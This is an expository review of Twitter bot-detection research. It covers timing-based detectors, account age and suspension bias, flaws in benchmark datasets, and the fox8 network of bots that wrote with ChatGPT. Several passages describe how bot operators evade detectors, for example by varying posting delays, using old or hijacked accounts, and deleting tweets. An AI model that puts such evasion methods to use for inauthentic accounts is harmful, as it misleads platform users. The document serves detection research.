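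DeBot flagged about 1,500 accounts a day. According to the University of New Mexico's *What is DeBot?*, DeBot had collected over 730,000 by March 2017. One of them, @DSGuarico, copied tweets by Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro about half a second apart, in sync with at least 50 other accounts.

In *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (2017), the same researchers checked a sample of flagged accounts in several ways:

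| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Twitter suspended the account within 12 weeks | About 45% |
| BotOrNot gave it a score of at least 50% | 59% |
| Its posting times failed a statistical test for single accounts | 76% |
| Synchronized tweets had the same text or original author | 78% |
| Paid judges found that synchronized tweets shared the same information | 94% |

The statistical test checks whether the minute and second at which an account posts are related, as they may be when a timer triggers the posts. It is the only check in the table that looks for mechanical timing in each account separately. The 94% comes from judges who compared 50 random pairs of accounts for similar text, links, authors and languages. It is not the share of flagged accounts that were bots, because the judges did not decide whether a program ran the accounts, and two people who retweet the same celebrity would also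 have passed.

DeBot also recorded deletions, which most detectors ignore. Over two hours, flagged accounts posted 13.8 tweets on average and deleted 9.4. Accounts that none of DeBot, BotOrNot or Twitter had flagged as suspicious posted 5.1 and deleted 0.7. Both groups therefore kept an average of 4.4 tweets, so a detector that calculates posting frequency from the tweets still on a profile would find no difference between them, although the flagged accounts posted more than twice as often.

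Chavoshi and colleagues admit that an operator can easily avoid this kind of detection by giving each account a different delay. DeBot kept finding new bots because many operators had not done this.

### RTbust and the timing of retweets

Retweets provide more timing information than other posts because each has two timestamps, its own and that of the original tweet. In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) built a detector that uses only these timestamps. They collected all 9,989,819 retweets in Italian from June 17 to 30, 2018, and kept the 63,762 accounts that averaged 2 to 50 retweets a day. They excluded the busiest accounts, which were obviously automated but harmless, because they wanted to find bots that imitated people.

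One study plotted the time of each retweet against the time of the original. Most people retweeted soon after the original appeared. Sometimes a person worked down a feed and retweeted several posts in a row, so that each original was older than the last. Some suspicious accounts nearly always retweeted within seconds. Others were active in sessions of almost equal length, with almost equal breaks between them, and retweeted only posts that had appeared since the session began. A third group systematically worked back through very old tweets and retweeted them.

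RTbust looks for groups of accounts with similar records rather than for these particular patterns. It trains a neural network to compress each account's record into eight numbers from which the network can approximately rebuild the record, then uses a clustering program to look for groups of accounts with similar numbers. RTbust labels every account in a group as a bot and every other account as human, on the assumption that people behave too differently from one another to form dense groups.

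Mazza and colleagues labeled about 1,000 accounts by hand, 51% of them as bots, to test the result:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on retweets per unit of time | 35.3% | 35.9% | 34.4% |
| Botometer | 69.5% | 31.0% | 58.3% |
| Digital DNA, with labeled examples | 65.6% | 89.8% | 71.1% |
| RTbust with 12 features chosen by hand | 52.8% | 77.1% | 53.6% |
| RTbust with learned features | 93.0% | 81.5% | 87.6% |

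The fixed limit, which flagged the quarter of accounts with the highest retweet rate, did worse than guessing. It caught 36% of the labeled bots but also flagged about two-thirds of the people. After the researchers removed the extreme accounts, those with a high retweet rate were slightly more likely to belong to people.

The 12 features chosen by hand included the average gap between retweets, its standard deviation, the average delay after the original tweet and the number of sessions. Clustering by these features was barely better than guessing, so the usual summaries of timing lost most of the useful information. The eight learned features kept more of it but are hard to interpret. Mazza and colleagues suggest using the plots to explain a classification afterwards.

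The accuracy of 87.6% is probably somewhat optimistic because, although RTbust forms groups without labels, the researchers used the labeled accounts to choose how many numbers the network should produce and the minimum group size. Digital DNA, which had reached about 97% accuracy on the Rome bots, had an accuracy of only 71% here, and about a third of the accounts it flagged were human.

### Lone bots and coordinated crowds

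Digital DNA, DeBot and RTbust classify an account by how closely it resembles others. Cresci and colleagues argue that this makes the methods harder to evade, because bots that serve the same purpose must behave alike in some way, however convincing each one is. The drawback is that a bot that resembles no other account looks human. DeBot needs at least two accounts, and RTbust worked best when it ignored groups of ten or fewer. A single weather bot that posts every hour could evade both, although an entropy measure would detect its regular timing.

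A bot can also go undetected because its partners are missing from the data. If a researcher collects tweets under one hashtag and only one account in a network of 300 has used it, the data contain no other account from the network to compare it with. DeBot searched only a small sample of Twitter's activity, so it probably missed many groups for this reason.

A detector can also mistake people for bots when they behave alike because they care about the same thing. On two days in April 2016, DeBot flagged about 12,000 accounts, many times its daily average. Most of them supported One Direction or two other pop groups, whose fans were voting online for the "Best Fan Army" award. Chavoshi and colleagues suggested that somebody had used bots to promote the bands or to cast votes. Both explanations assume that the accounts were automated, but thousands of teenagers repeating the same messages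 before a deadline might also match closely enough for DeBot to flag at least some of them.

RTbust's largest discovery raises a similar doubt. It was a group of almost 300 accounts that retweeted hardly anybody except the Italian singer Valerio Scanu and an account named ArmataScanu ("Scanu Army"). Mazza and colleagues examined the accounts and concluded that they were a botnet, a network of bots under common control. The tight synchronization of some accounts supports this, but the network as a whole was only loosely synchronized. Devoted fans might also open accounts just to retweet a singer and work back through old posts.

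Shared behavior did not always mean automation in the Rome data either. Cresci and colleagues labeled only about half of the accounts that retweeted the candidate as bots, and did not have enough reason to call the rest automated.

Requiring repeated matches can reduce such mistakes. *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) links two accounts only if they post nearly the same words at nearly the same time, for several different tweets and on several occasions. This excludes most coincidences, but it may still link fans who share every new post by the same singer for years. Evidence from each account separately, such as hundreds of actions less than a second apart, would help distinguish those fans from bots.

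## Duration of activity: account age, lifetime and suspension

A detector can use an account's age without comparing the account with any other. Age would separate bots from people well if operators registered bots in bulk and Twitter suspended them within weeks, because few bot accounts would then be old. It works less well if operators buy, steal or stockpile old accounts. Any rule against young accounts also flags people who have just joined.

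### Age, span of activity and survival

Some studies of bots measure an account's age, its span of activity, and how long it lasts before suspension. The three can differ widely. Suppose someone registers an account on January 1, 2018, and leaves it unused until March 1, 2021. The account then posts until May 31, and Twitter suspends it on November 30 of that year.

| Quantity | Start | End | Length |
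|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the last post | Registration | Last post | 3 years 5 months |
| Span of activity | First post | Last post | 3 months |
| Survival until suspension | Registration | Suspension | 3 years 11 months |

An account can stay open long after it stops posting. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021), a study of black-market accounts, found that 94% of the accounts in one dataset were active between March and August 2017. They were otherwise mostly idle, although Twitter had not suspended them. Twitter's limits on data hid what 263 of them did before March, so some may have started earlier.

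An account that Twitter has not suspended has no survival time yet, so a study that leaves such accounts out makes bots seem shorter-lived than they are.

### New accounts and suspension

Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (*How does Twitter account moderation work?*, 2022) collected accounts that tweeted about Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the 2022 French presidential election. On May 23, 2022, they checked which of these accounts Twitter had suspended. "New" accounts are those opened during the collection period, which lasted about nine weeks for Ukraine and six for France. The rates for older accounts are calculated from the paper's counts.

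| | Ukraine | French election |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 15.0 million | 2.8 million |
| New accounts that Twitter suspended | 14% | 8.8% |
| Older accounts that Twitter suspended | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| New accounts as a share of all suspended accounts | 42.1% | 28.5% |

Twitter suspended new accounts at 12 to 13 times the rate of older ones, so account age helps predict suspension. But a rule that flagged every new account would have flagged at least six accounts that Twitter did not suspend for each one that it did, and would have missed more than half of the suspended accounts.

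Suspension is also a poor substitute for a bot label. Twitter suspends people for hate speech and other offenses, and Pierri and colleagues did not separate automated accounts from the rest. They suspected that Twitter used account age to find suspicious accounts. If so, a detector trained on suspended accounts would partly learn Twitter's rule. *I'll be back* (2021) found that more than 47.6% of the suspended accounts in its data were created in the two months before a 2019 election. Accounts that Twitter suspended and later restored had creation dates much like those of normal accounts, as one would expect if Twitter had suspended many of them by mistake.

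The new accounts that Twitter suspended during the two events had a median lifespan of one day. The study's design lowered this figure, because an account opened during a period of six or nine weeks had little time to age. Twitter does not publish suspension dates, so Pierri and colleagues used the date of the last tweet by or to the account in their data. An account that posted once about Ukraine and then advertised cryptocurrency for a month would count as having lasted a day. They also cite an earlier study of over 2 million suspended accounts, more than 60% of which had been active for over two years.

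### The Cambridge studies

Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared the account ages and habits of bots and people in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), using data from April 2016. Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft trained a classifier on essentially the same accounts in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues later published a longer comparison, *A Large-scale Behavioural Analysis of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2019).

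The researchers sorted accounts into four bands by number of followers, because a news channel with 10 million followers and a spam account with 1,000 have little in common. Four undergraduates then labeled 1,525 accounts as bots and 2,010 as humans. They counted any account that consistently used automation as a bot, including CNN. Their individual labels matched the final ones for 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on the band. Labels from BotOrNot, the early version of Botometer, matched for only 48%.

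The classifier used some of the clues that had guided the labeling, including creation date, tweet frequency and posting programs. The classifier in the study by Chu and colleagues also reused clues from the labeling.

The posts per account in this table follow from totals in the 2019 article:

| Followers | Bots | Humans | Older on average | Posts per bot | Posts per human | Classifier accuracy |
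|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 499 | 794 | Humans | 49 | 17 | 88.3% |
| About 100,000 | 707 | 740 | No clear difference | 209 | 112 | 85.7% |
| About 1 million | 295 | 450 | No clear difference | 493 | 351 | 91.8% |
| Over 9 million | 24 | 26 | Bots | 2,971 | 3,040 | 100% |

Age had opposite effects in the bottom and top bands. The most popular bots belonged to organizations such as CNN and National Geographic that had joined Twitter early. Younger bots retweeted, replied and posted links more aggressively than older ones. The 2017 report stresses that the oldest bot account was slightly older than the oldest human account (3,437 days against 3,429). This is weak evidence about bots in general, since both accounts dated from Twitter's first year.

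The researchers started with 21 features and removed them one by one to find the smallest set that gave the best accuracy. With all bands mixed, accuracy was 86.4%, compared with about 56% for labelling every account human. Account age was one of 12 features that remained in the best set in all five test runs.

When the researchers tested each band separately, age and the number of links were no longer among the most informative features. The leading features were tweet frequency, retweets received per tweet, subscriptions to lists, the amount of uploaded media, and the use of mobile apps and automation services. One likely reason age dropped out is that older accounts have more followers. In mixed data, age helps the classifier estimate an account's popularity and interpret its other features accordingly, but it helps little with this within a single band.

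Age became useful again when the researchers trained the classifier on three bands and tested it on the fourth. Tweet frequency was among the most informative features in all three experiments, so it is more dependable than age. The paper does not report how much accuracy fell without either feature. Its accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best feature sets using the test accounts, and the 100% figure is based on only 50 accounts.

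### Why celebrities resembled bots

In the lower three bands, bots retweeted 2.2 times as often as people. In the top band, people retweeted 1.54 times as often as bots, and the two groups posted and replied at similar rates. A University of Cambridge news release led with this result.

Gilani and colleagues suggested that celebrities or their managers used scheduling tools such as Buffer and Sprinklr to stay active and answer fans. About 92% of all the human accounts posted only through Twitter's website or mobile apps, so such tools were otherwise rare among people. The tools also make it harder to label accounts, since a singer whose staff schedule every post arguably meets the researchers' definition of a bot. Audiences still responded differently to the two groups, with human celebrities receiving 27 times as many likes per tweet as the bots in their follower band.

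The posting counts are puzzling. The 2019 article says the data came from a stream carrying 1% of all tweets. At that rate, 3,040 captured posts in a month would mean about 300,000 actual posts. Even if 3,040 is the complete count, 100 posts a day seems high for people such as Katy Perry and Bill Gates, whom the 2017 report gives as examples of this band. Twitter's stream also included a copy of the original tweet with each retweet, so fans' retweets may have inflated the celebrities' counts. The article does not explain how it avoided this.

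### Accounts missing from the sample

Gilani's students skipped accounts that Twitter had already suspended. This creates survival bias, because the sample contains only accounts that lasted long enough for someone to label them.

Suspensions can greatly affect how useful account age seems for detecting bots. Suppose that 120 of a platform's 200 bots (60%) are new, compared with 25% of its human users. The platform then suspends 90 of the 120 new bots and 8 of the 80 old ones. A researcher who collects data afterwards finds 30 new bots and 72 old ones, so only 29% of the remaining bots are new. Age now seems almost useless, although it worked well before the suspensions.

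Training on suspended accounts causes the opposite error. If a platform suspends new accounts more readily than old ones, the bots it misses are likely to be older than those it catches, and a detector trained on the caught ones will rely too much on account age.

In October 2021, Elmas tried to re-download a random sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020 and could retrieve only 61% (*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, 2023). For tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the figure was 15%, because Twitter had suspended many of the accounts that promoted it. Suspensions were the main cause of the losses, but users had also deleted tweets themselves. Researchers who want to study short-lived bots therefore have to collect tweets as they appear.

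### Bots that attacked Turkish trends

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes bots that researchers could find only by collecting tweets as they appeared. These bots pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. Hundreds of accounts posted at about the same time, each combining the slogan with a few random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". They usually deleted the tweets within ten minutes, but Twitter's algorithm did not check for deletions, so the slogan still reached the list. In the summer of 2019, such slogans made up an average of 47% of the daily top five trends in Turkey.

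The researchers confirmed that a program was posting the tweets. They gave a test account's password to a website that the fake trends advertised, and the account then posted and deleted 563 such tweets in six months.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) followed the attacks until 2022, mainly using the Internet Archive's 1% sample of tweets, which also records deletions. A program looked for tweets of two to nine words that began with a lowercase letter and contained only letters, emojis or parentheses. It classified a trend as fake if the sample held at least four of these tweets (about 400 across Twitter) and the accounts had deleted more than 45% of them. On test data, it found 98.9% of the fake trends and flagged no genuine ones. Elmas identified 212,916 bots in total, including accounts found by tracking 5,000 known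 bots live.

The method combines wording with the timing of deletions and doesn't need account age. Age would have been misleading because many of the accounts belonged to real people and were as old as any real person's account. In a sample of 1,031 attacking accounts, the first study found 486 that wrote original posts and held conversations. The researchers reached 13 owners and confirmed that attackers had partial control of their accounts. Such an account is a cyborg, though its owner may not know it.

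Other accounts first attacked years after they were registered. In one group of about 2,000, 62% were registered between 2012 and 2014 but made no attacks before January 2019. Among all the accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% had first attacked more than a year after registration and only 14% within three months. These percentages may overstate the delay, because Twitter may have removed more of the accounts that attacked soon after registration.

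Twitter acted against the bots in six waves according to the 2023 study's abstract, or seven according to its introduction. In 2018 and early 2019, Twitter mostly removed the accounts. Later, most of them stopped attacking without being removed, including more than 10,000 in October and November 2021. Elmas attributes the stops to Twitter locking the accounts, although some operators may have abandoned theirs. New bots soon replaced the old ones, apparently from stocks of accounts that the operators had kept or could buy. Of the surviving accounts registered in 2020, 84% started attacking in 2021 or later.

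About 40% of the accounts had been suspended or deleted by February 2023, regardless of how many attacks the sample had recorded for them. Elmas took this as possible evidence that Twitter ignored how active a bot was. But an account that Twitter suspends early has no chance to make many attacks, and this could hide a higher risk of suspension for the busiest accounts.

Because the bots deleted their tweets, 87% of the surviving accounts appeared inactive for at least a month while they were still attacking, and 9% had no visible tweets. A detector that uses only surviving posts would calculate a posting frequency of zero for these accounts, with no gaps to measure and no text to classify. It would probably classify a hijacked account as human because the owner's genuine posts would still be there. DeBot collected tweets by keyword, so using it would have required knowing each slogan before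 the attack. According to Elmas, at least five studies wrongly attributed the hashtag "Syrians Get Out" to the public because their data did not include the bots that started it.

### Sudden changes in old accounts

Operators can obtain old accounts, so a detector might instead look for old accounts that suddenly change. In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) studied accounts that take on a new identity or purpose while hiding their past and keeping their followers. They describe a Turkish account that posed as an attractive woman and posted romantic quotes until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner sold it on an underground forum, and the buyer deleted the old tweets and used it to attack an organization close to the opposition.

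The researchers compared profiles before and after accounts changed their user names. 32% of repurposed accounts had fewer tweets after the change, compared with 5% of the others. Among accounts that Twitter had linked to state campaigns, repurposing often followed a long period of inactivity, but this was not the case among popular accounts.

The team then trained a classifier on changes in names and profile descriptions. On popular accounts, its AUC was 0.88. It detected 93% of the repurposed accounts but also flagged 37% of the rest. The rest were difficult cases because nearly all had changed their names and descriptions drastically, so the false positive rate would be much lower among ordinary accounts. The classifier flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts. Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the flagged accounts by May 2022, but this does not show how many were flagged correctly,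 because repurposing was not explicitly against Twitter's rules. Elmas and colleagues recommend that an expert check every result.

The evidence for changes in behavior is weaker than for changes in profiles. A classifier that looked only for a new writing style found 35.5% of the repurposed popular accounts, though it had just 1% of each account's tweets. In another test, a simple classifier's AUC rose only from 0.785 to 0.794 when the researchers added the length of inactivity, changes in the numbers of posts and followers, and other profile data. They did not test changes in posting hours or in the gaps between posts, which might reveal that a program had taken over from a person.

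A new owner may also post by hand, so a repurposed account isn't necessarily a bot. This method could also miss the hijacked Turkish accounts, because attackers could use them without changing the profile. Gilani's students noticed some accounts that seemed to have switched between program and human control, in either direction, especially in the band with about 100,000 followers. The study gave each of these accounts a single label for the whole month, so it could not measure when or how their behavior changed.

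## Whether test scores measure bots or datasets: the MIT re-examination

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) re-examined 11 public benchmark datasets, including the accounts that Gilani's students labeled, in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had wanted to study how harmful information spreads and first needed to separate people from bots. According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, they ran a standard algorithm on one dataset and immediately got 99% accuracy. They assumed they had made a mistake, but another dataset gave a similar result.

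The 11 datasets also include the accounts used for digital DNA, RTbust and the PAN 2019 competition. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the 11 datasets, so a fault in this data affects much of the research on bot detection.

### Detectors with one or two questions

A decision tree sorts accounts with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account follows more than 500 others. A learning algorithm picks the questions that best separate labeled bots from labeled humans. Hays and colleagues limited each tree to four questions per account, and used fewer if the extra ones added little. They gave each tree only the kinds of features that the best published detector for the same dataset had used.

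These are some of the rules that came out:

| Dataset | Question | Kind of signal | Accuracy of the rule | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | Has the account ever tweeted the word "earthquake"? | Text | 98% | About 100% |
| Cresci-2017 | Has it liked more than 16 tweets? | Total of past activity | 98% | About 100% |
| Caverlee-2011 | Did it open after November 27, 2009? Does it follow more than 508 accounts? | Account age and a profile count | 91% | 99% |
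| TwiBot-20 | Is it verified? | Profile status | 82% | 87% |

In Cresci-2017, a "yes" to either question means the account is human. None of the four rules uses the gaps between posts or the hours of activity.

Hays and colleagues give a published accuracy for ten of the datasets, and their small decision trees came within five percentage points of it on seven. For some of these seven, accuracy makes the tree look better than it was. On a 2013 spam dataset, the tree was right for 96% of accounts, but 91% of the accounts were human, and its F1 score was 19 points below the best detector's.

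The trees did worst on the RTbust accounts, with an accuracy of 71%. Hays and colleagues at MIT did not have the retweet times that RTbust uses. They put the trees 22 percentage points behind RTbust, apparently because they mistook its precision of 93.0% for its accuracy. Mazza and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.6% for RTbust, so the gap is about 17 points.

### How the method of collection gets into the score

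The "earthquake" rule works because the humans in Cresci-2017 had taken part in an earlier study of natural disasters. When someone tweeted the word, an automated account replied to ask about their situation. The bots came from spam campaigns, which had no reason to mention earthquakes.

The other rules have similar explanations. Honeypots caught the spam accounts in Caverlee-2011 over about eight months from December 2009. Twitter probably suspended such accounts quickly, so very few of those in the dataset were created more than a month before collection began. Researchers built TwiBot-20 by starting from well-known users and following their connections outward. They automatically labeled every verified account human, but discarded other accounts if the annotators disagreed too much. The rule that checks for verification therefore largely repeats a labeling step.

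Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 bots that researchers bought from one seller and 1,000 humans, of whom 900 are politicians, journalists and athletes. Those 900 all have more than 5,000 followers, while the bots and the 100 ordinary users all have fewer. A rule that labels an account human if it has more than 5,000 followers, and a bot otherwise, would classify 1,900 of the 2,000 accounts correctly, or 95%.

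The researchers then try the rule on 1,000 ordinary users, 20 of whom have more than 5,000 followers, and on 1,000 more bots from the same seller. The rule still catches every bot, but it also flags 980 people, so its accuracy is 51%. If the bots come instead from a seller that gives each one 10,000 fake followers, the rule still flags the 980 people but misses every bot, and its accuracy falls to 1%. Cross-validation on the original benchmark would not have revealed either problem.

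### Why one kind of signal can win by accident

The choice of seller can also decide whether text or timing looks better. Suppose that two research teams each buy a batch of bots and compare them with the same group of people:

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opened in the same week | Stolen, several years old |
| Posts | Copied from many real people | Written from one template |
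| Schedule | Every 30 minutes | Random times during the day |
| Signals that do best | Account age and timing | Text |

The team with batch A will report that activity identifies bots better than wording does, and the team with batch B will report the opposite. Each result would be correct for its own batch but would provide little evidence about other bots.

Several results from real data are open to this objection. De Nicola and colleagues' profile features separated self-declared bots from celebrities almost perfectly, but these two groups differ in far more than automation. According to Hays and colleagues, the RTbust annotators identified bots by suspicious patterns in retweet timing. That would give a detector that uses retweet timing an advantage over Botometer and digital DNA on these accounts, even if it did no better on others.

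Pozzana and Ferrara's hand-labeled humans are the people from the earthquake study, all of whom had answered a stranger's question. This could have exaggerated the difference in replies between people and bots.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

If the simple rules described real differences between bots and people, a classifier trained on one dataset should work on the others. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests on ten datasets. They used four profile counts that nearly all the datasets contain: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and the number of Twitter lists that include the account. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots caught and the share of humans not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

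Across all the results published in the MIT re-examination, balanced accuracy averaged 0.82 when the training and test accounts came from the same dataset and 0.58 when they came from different ones. The classifier trained on TwiBot-20 scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on each of the other nine datasets. The classifier trained on the RTbust accounts scored 0.35 on the 2013 spam dataset. A score so far below 0.5 suggests that the bots in one dataset resemble the humans in the other.

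A few classifiers did work on other datasets. The one trained on Cresci-2017 scored 0.93 on the same group's 2015 dataset, but both contain the same purchased fake followers. It also scored 0.88 on accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections, and a classifier trained on those accounts scored 0.84 on Cresci-2017. Hays and colleagues suggest that one research group collected all three datasets in similar ways, but the midterm accounts came from Botometer's developers, not from Cresci's group. The two midterm results are some evidence that profile counts can identify certain bots outside the training dataset.

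The researchers then trained a classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out:

| Dataset left out | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gilani-2017 | 58% | 0.52 |
| RTbust | 52% | 0.53 |
| TwiBot-20 | 52% | 0.55 |
| Accounts that Botometer users reported as misclassified | 64% | 0.56 |
| Accounts tweeting about shares | 55% | 0.56 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 56% | 0.57 |
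| 2013 spam dataset | 32% | 0.62 |
| 2018 midterm elections | 77% | 0.77 |
| Cresci-2015 | 87% | 0.83 |
| Cresci-2017 | 83% | 0.84 |

On accounts from the datasets used for training, balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.83. On the 2013 spam dataset, the classifier caught about 99% of the bots but also wrongly flagged about 75% of the people as bots, as calculated from the published figures.

The classifiers in this test used only profile counts, so their failure doesn't show that classifiers based on wording or the gaps between posts would transfer equally badly. Hays and colleagues got similar results when they used every feature each pair of datasets shared, but few datasets included tweets.

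One possible explanation for the poor transfer is that each dataset holds a different type of bot. Version 4 of Botometer has a separate classifier for each type for this reason. To test this explanation, Hays and colleagues took bots of the same type and trained small decision trees to guess which dataset each came from. For fake followers, a tree with one question picked the right one of two datasets 97% of the time. For spammers, a tree with up to four questions picked the right one of seven datasets, also 97% of the time, partly because one campaign tweeted in Italian. Two samples of the same type of bot could thus be very different, so a classifier trained on that type could still fail on a new sample of it.

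### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of text with timing or account history needs to meet at least three conditions:

- The bots and humans come from the same source, through the same search or crawl.
- Researchers collected both groups over the same period.
- Whoever labeled the accounts did not use the features under comparison.

Even when bots and humans are collected together, a test can favor detectors that use the same clues as the labels. In the 2013 spam dataset, both groups came from one crawl, but the labels depended on whether an account had tweeted a known malicious link, so any detector that examines links has an advantage. Gilani and colleagues took all their accounts from one stream in one month, but their annotators and their classifier used some of the same clues. The small tree scored 77% on their accounts, nine points below the best published detector. Using one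 stream may have removed some of the easy clues.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because outsiders can see little beyond an account's posts, profile and activity. Researchers could run or buy the bots themselves, but then they face the problem of the single batch. X could label accounts using login records and other data that outsiders never see, and Hays and colleagues ask platforms to provide reliable labels. Until platforms do, a team comparing text with timing could at least have one group of annotators label accounts without seeing timestamps and another without seeing text, then check whether the same method scores better on both sets of labels.

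Hays and colleagues also recommend that researchers report how they sampled and labeled accounts, and train a small decision tree alongside any complex detector. If a tree with only one question does nearly as well as a neural network, the researchers should find out why before they publish the network's score.

### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci's group, whose data produced the "earthquake" rule, responded the same year in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that classifiers trained on labeled accounts depend heavily on their training data and struggle with unfamiliar bots, and added that earlier studies had already found this. They also listed the belief that bot detection is a solved task among the common misconceptions about the field.

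They accused the MIT team of "feature leakage", or training a model on information that would not be available in real use. They thought the team had exploited its knowledge of the keyword used to find the humans. They also considered it unfair to compare a decision tree made for one dataset with a detector meant for general use.

This objection is only partly right. Hays and colleagues say that they examined the "earthquake" accounts only after training the tree, and that they don't recommend any of their trees as bot detectors. The leak is in the dataset, so any text classifier trained on the same tweets can learn the same word. But the objection is right that a simple rule scoring 98% doesn't prove that a neural network with a similar score relies on the same clue, though the network's score alone can't show whether it does.

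Cresci and colleagues also pointed out that the study tested only classifiers trained on labels, not detectors such as RTbust, which look for groups of similar accounts without using labels. Such detectors can't learn patterns in how a dataset was labeled during training, but an unusual dataset can still inflate their scores. Digital DNA, for example, did far better on the Rome bots than on the Italian retweeters.

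Their best argument is that an unbiased collection of bots may be impossible. Operators create bots in groups that share a purpose and a style, and outsiders don't know how many groups remain hidden. Some of the peculiarities that Hays and colleagues found may therefore come from the bots themselves. But the argument doesn't explain why human accounts also differed between datasets. A small decision tree could identify which of six datasets a human came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, against 0.17 for random guessing. Human accounts aren't created in groups by one operator, so these differences probably reflect how researchers found them.

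Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2025), including two of Botometer's developers, published the revised article in *Social Science Computer Review*. They still call the comparison unfair but grant that the approach "can highlight biases in certain datasets". They now recommend that several annotators label each account independently, using public criteria, and rate its degree of automation instead of choosing between "bot" and "human". This would make labels more consistent but not independent of the tested features, because annotators who all look at posting times would still be relying on the same clue.

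### Benchmarks and tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not fixed the fault in the datasets, although some now test for it. Many still use the datasets that Hays and colleagues criticized. *RoGBot* (2025) evaluates a new detector on Cresci-2015, Cresci-2017 and PAN 2019. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta and colleagues, 2026) trains most of its detectors on TwiBot-20, Cresci-2017 and Caverlee-2011. In each of these three datasets, one or two questions about an account are nearly enough to tell bots from humans. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses two newer datasets of bots that write with language models.

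The detector paper *CSC* (2026) uses TwiBot-22, the largest newer benchmark, as its main test. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) collected a million accounts by starting from an AI conference's account and following connections outward. All the accounts come from one crawl in early 2022, so the dataset meets the first two conditions for a fair comparison.

Experts labeled only 1,000 of the accounts in TwiBot-22 by hand. For the rest, Feng and colleagues combined handwritten rules, such as spam keywords and verified status, with existing detectors that used creation time, follower count and similar features. A detector that uses account age and does well on TwiBot-22 may therefore be reproducing labels that depended on account age. Feng and colleagues do not list gaps between posts among the features, so a comparison on this dataset would probably favor profile data and text over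 timing.

The final labels agreed with the experts' on 90.5% of the 200 accounts set aside for checking. In the full dataset, 14% of accounts are labeled bots. If the experts labeled a similar share of the 200 as bots, labeling every account human would have matched their labels about 86% of the time.

In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) built false clues into three datasets, Cresci-2015, Cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20. For example, they trained a text classifier on bots with positive tweets and people with negative ones. On TwiBot-20, its accuracy on a balanced test fell from 68.5% to 52.3%. When they reversed the clue, giving bots the negative tweets and people the positive ones, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 5.1%, because the classifier had relied almost entirely on mood. Real datasets rarely contain such a perfect false clue, so these figures are not an estimate of how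 much accuracy published detectors would lose. The researchers tested only clues in the text, but a bot seller's posting schedule could mislead a timing detector in the same way.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on TwiBot-20 and on a 2023 dataset of language-model bots. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and for humans. A random forest using profile data scored 60% on TwiBot-20 and 23% on the 2023 dataset. Their method, a small language model that uses profile data and summaries of posts, scored 77% and 94%. Training penalizes the model for using features that reveal which dataset an account came from. Without this penalty and a related step, accuracy was almost three percentage points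 lower on both datasets.

This is progress, but the 79.8% accuracy on TwiBot-20 is still below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking whether an account was verified. They had the advantage of deriving their rule from TwiBot-20 itself. The new method may also have learned a similar rule, since one of its 13 training datasets consists entirely of verified celebrities. Such a rule can still work on a new dataset if the training and test datasets both use well-known people as their human examples.

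The study also tested whether adding the summaries of posts to the profile data improved detection. Accuracy stayed at 79.8% on TwiBot-20 but rose from 90.5% to 96.4% on the language-model bots. Qiao and colleagues call these summaries "behavioral", but they cover the topics, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose of posts, all of which come from the wording. The comparison therefore shows what text adds to profile data, but it doesn't cover timing.

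## Bots that write with language models: fox8, TRACE-Bot and account history

Much of the research on language-model bots, including several studies from 2026, relies on one network of Twitter accounts from early 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, named it fox8 after a website it promoted. Its 1,140 accounts apparently wrote with ChatGPT, and the researchers found them only because the operator had not filtered the output.

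### How ChatGPT's refusals exposed fox8

In early 2023, ChatGPT often refused forbidden requests with a stock message that included the words "as an AI language model". If nobody checked the answer, a bot that received this message posted it as a tweet.

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for this phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 accounts they checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets but took their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers collected every account that linked to any of the three sites, which gave them the 1,140 accounts.

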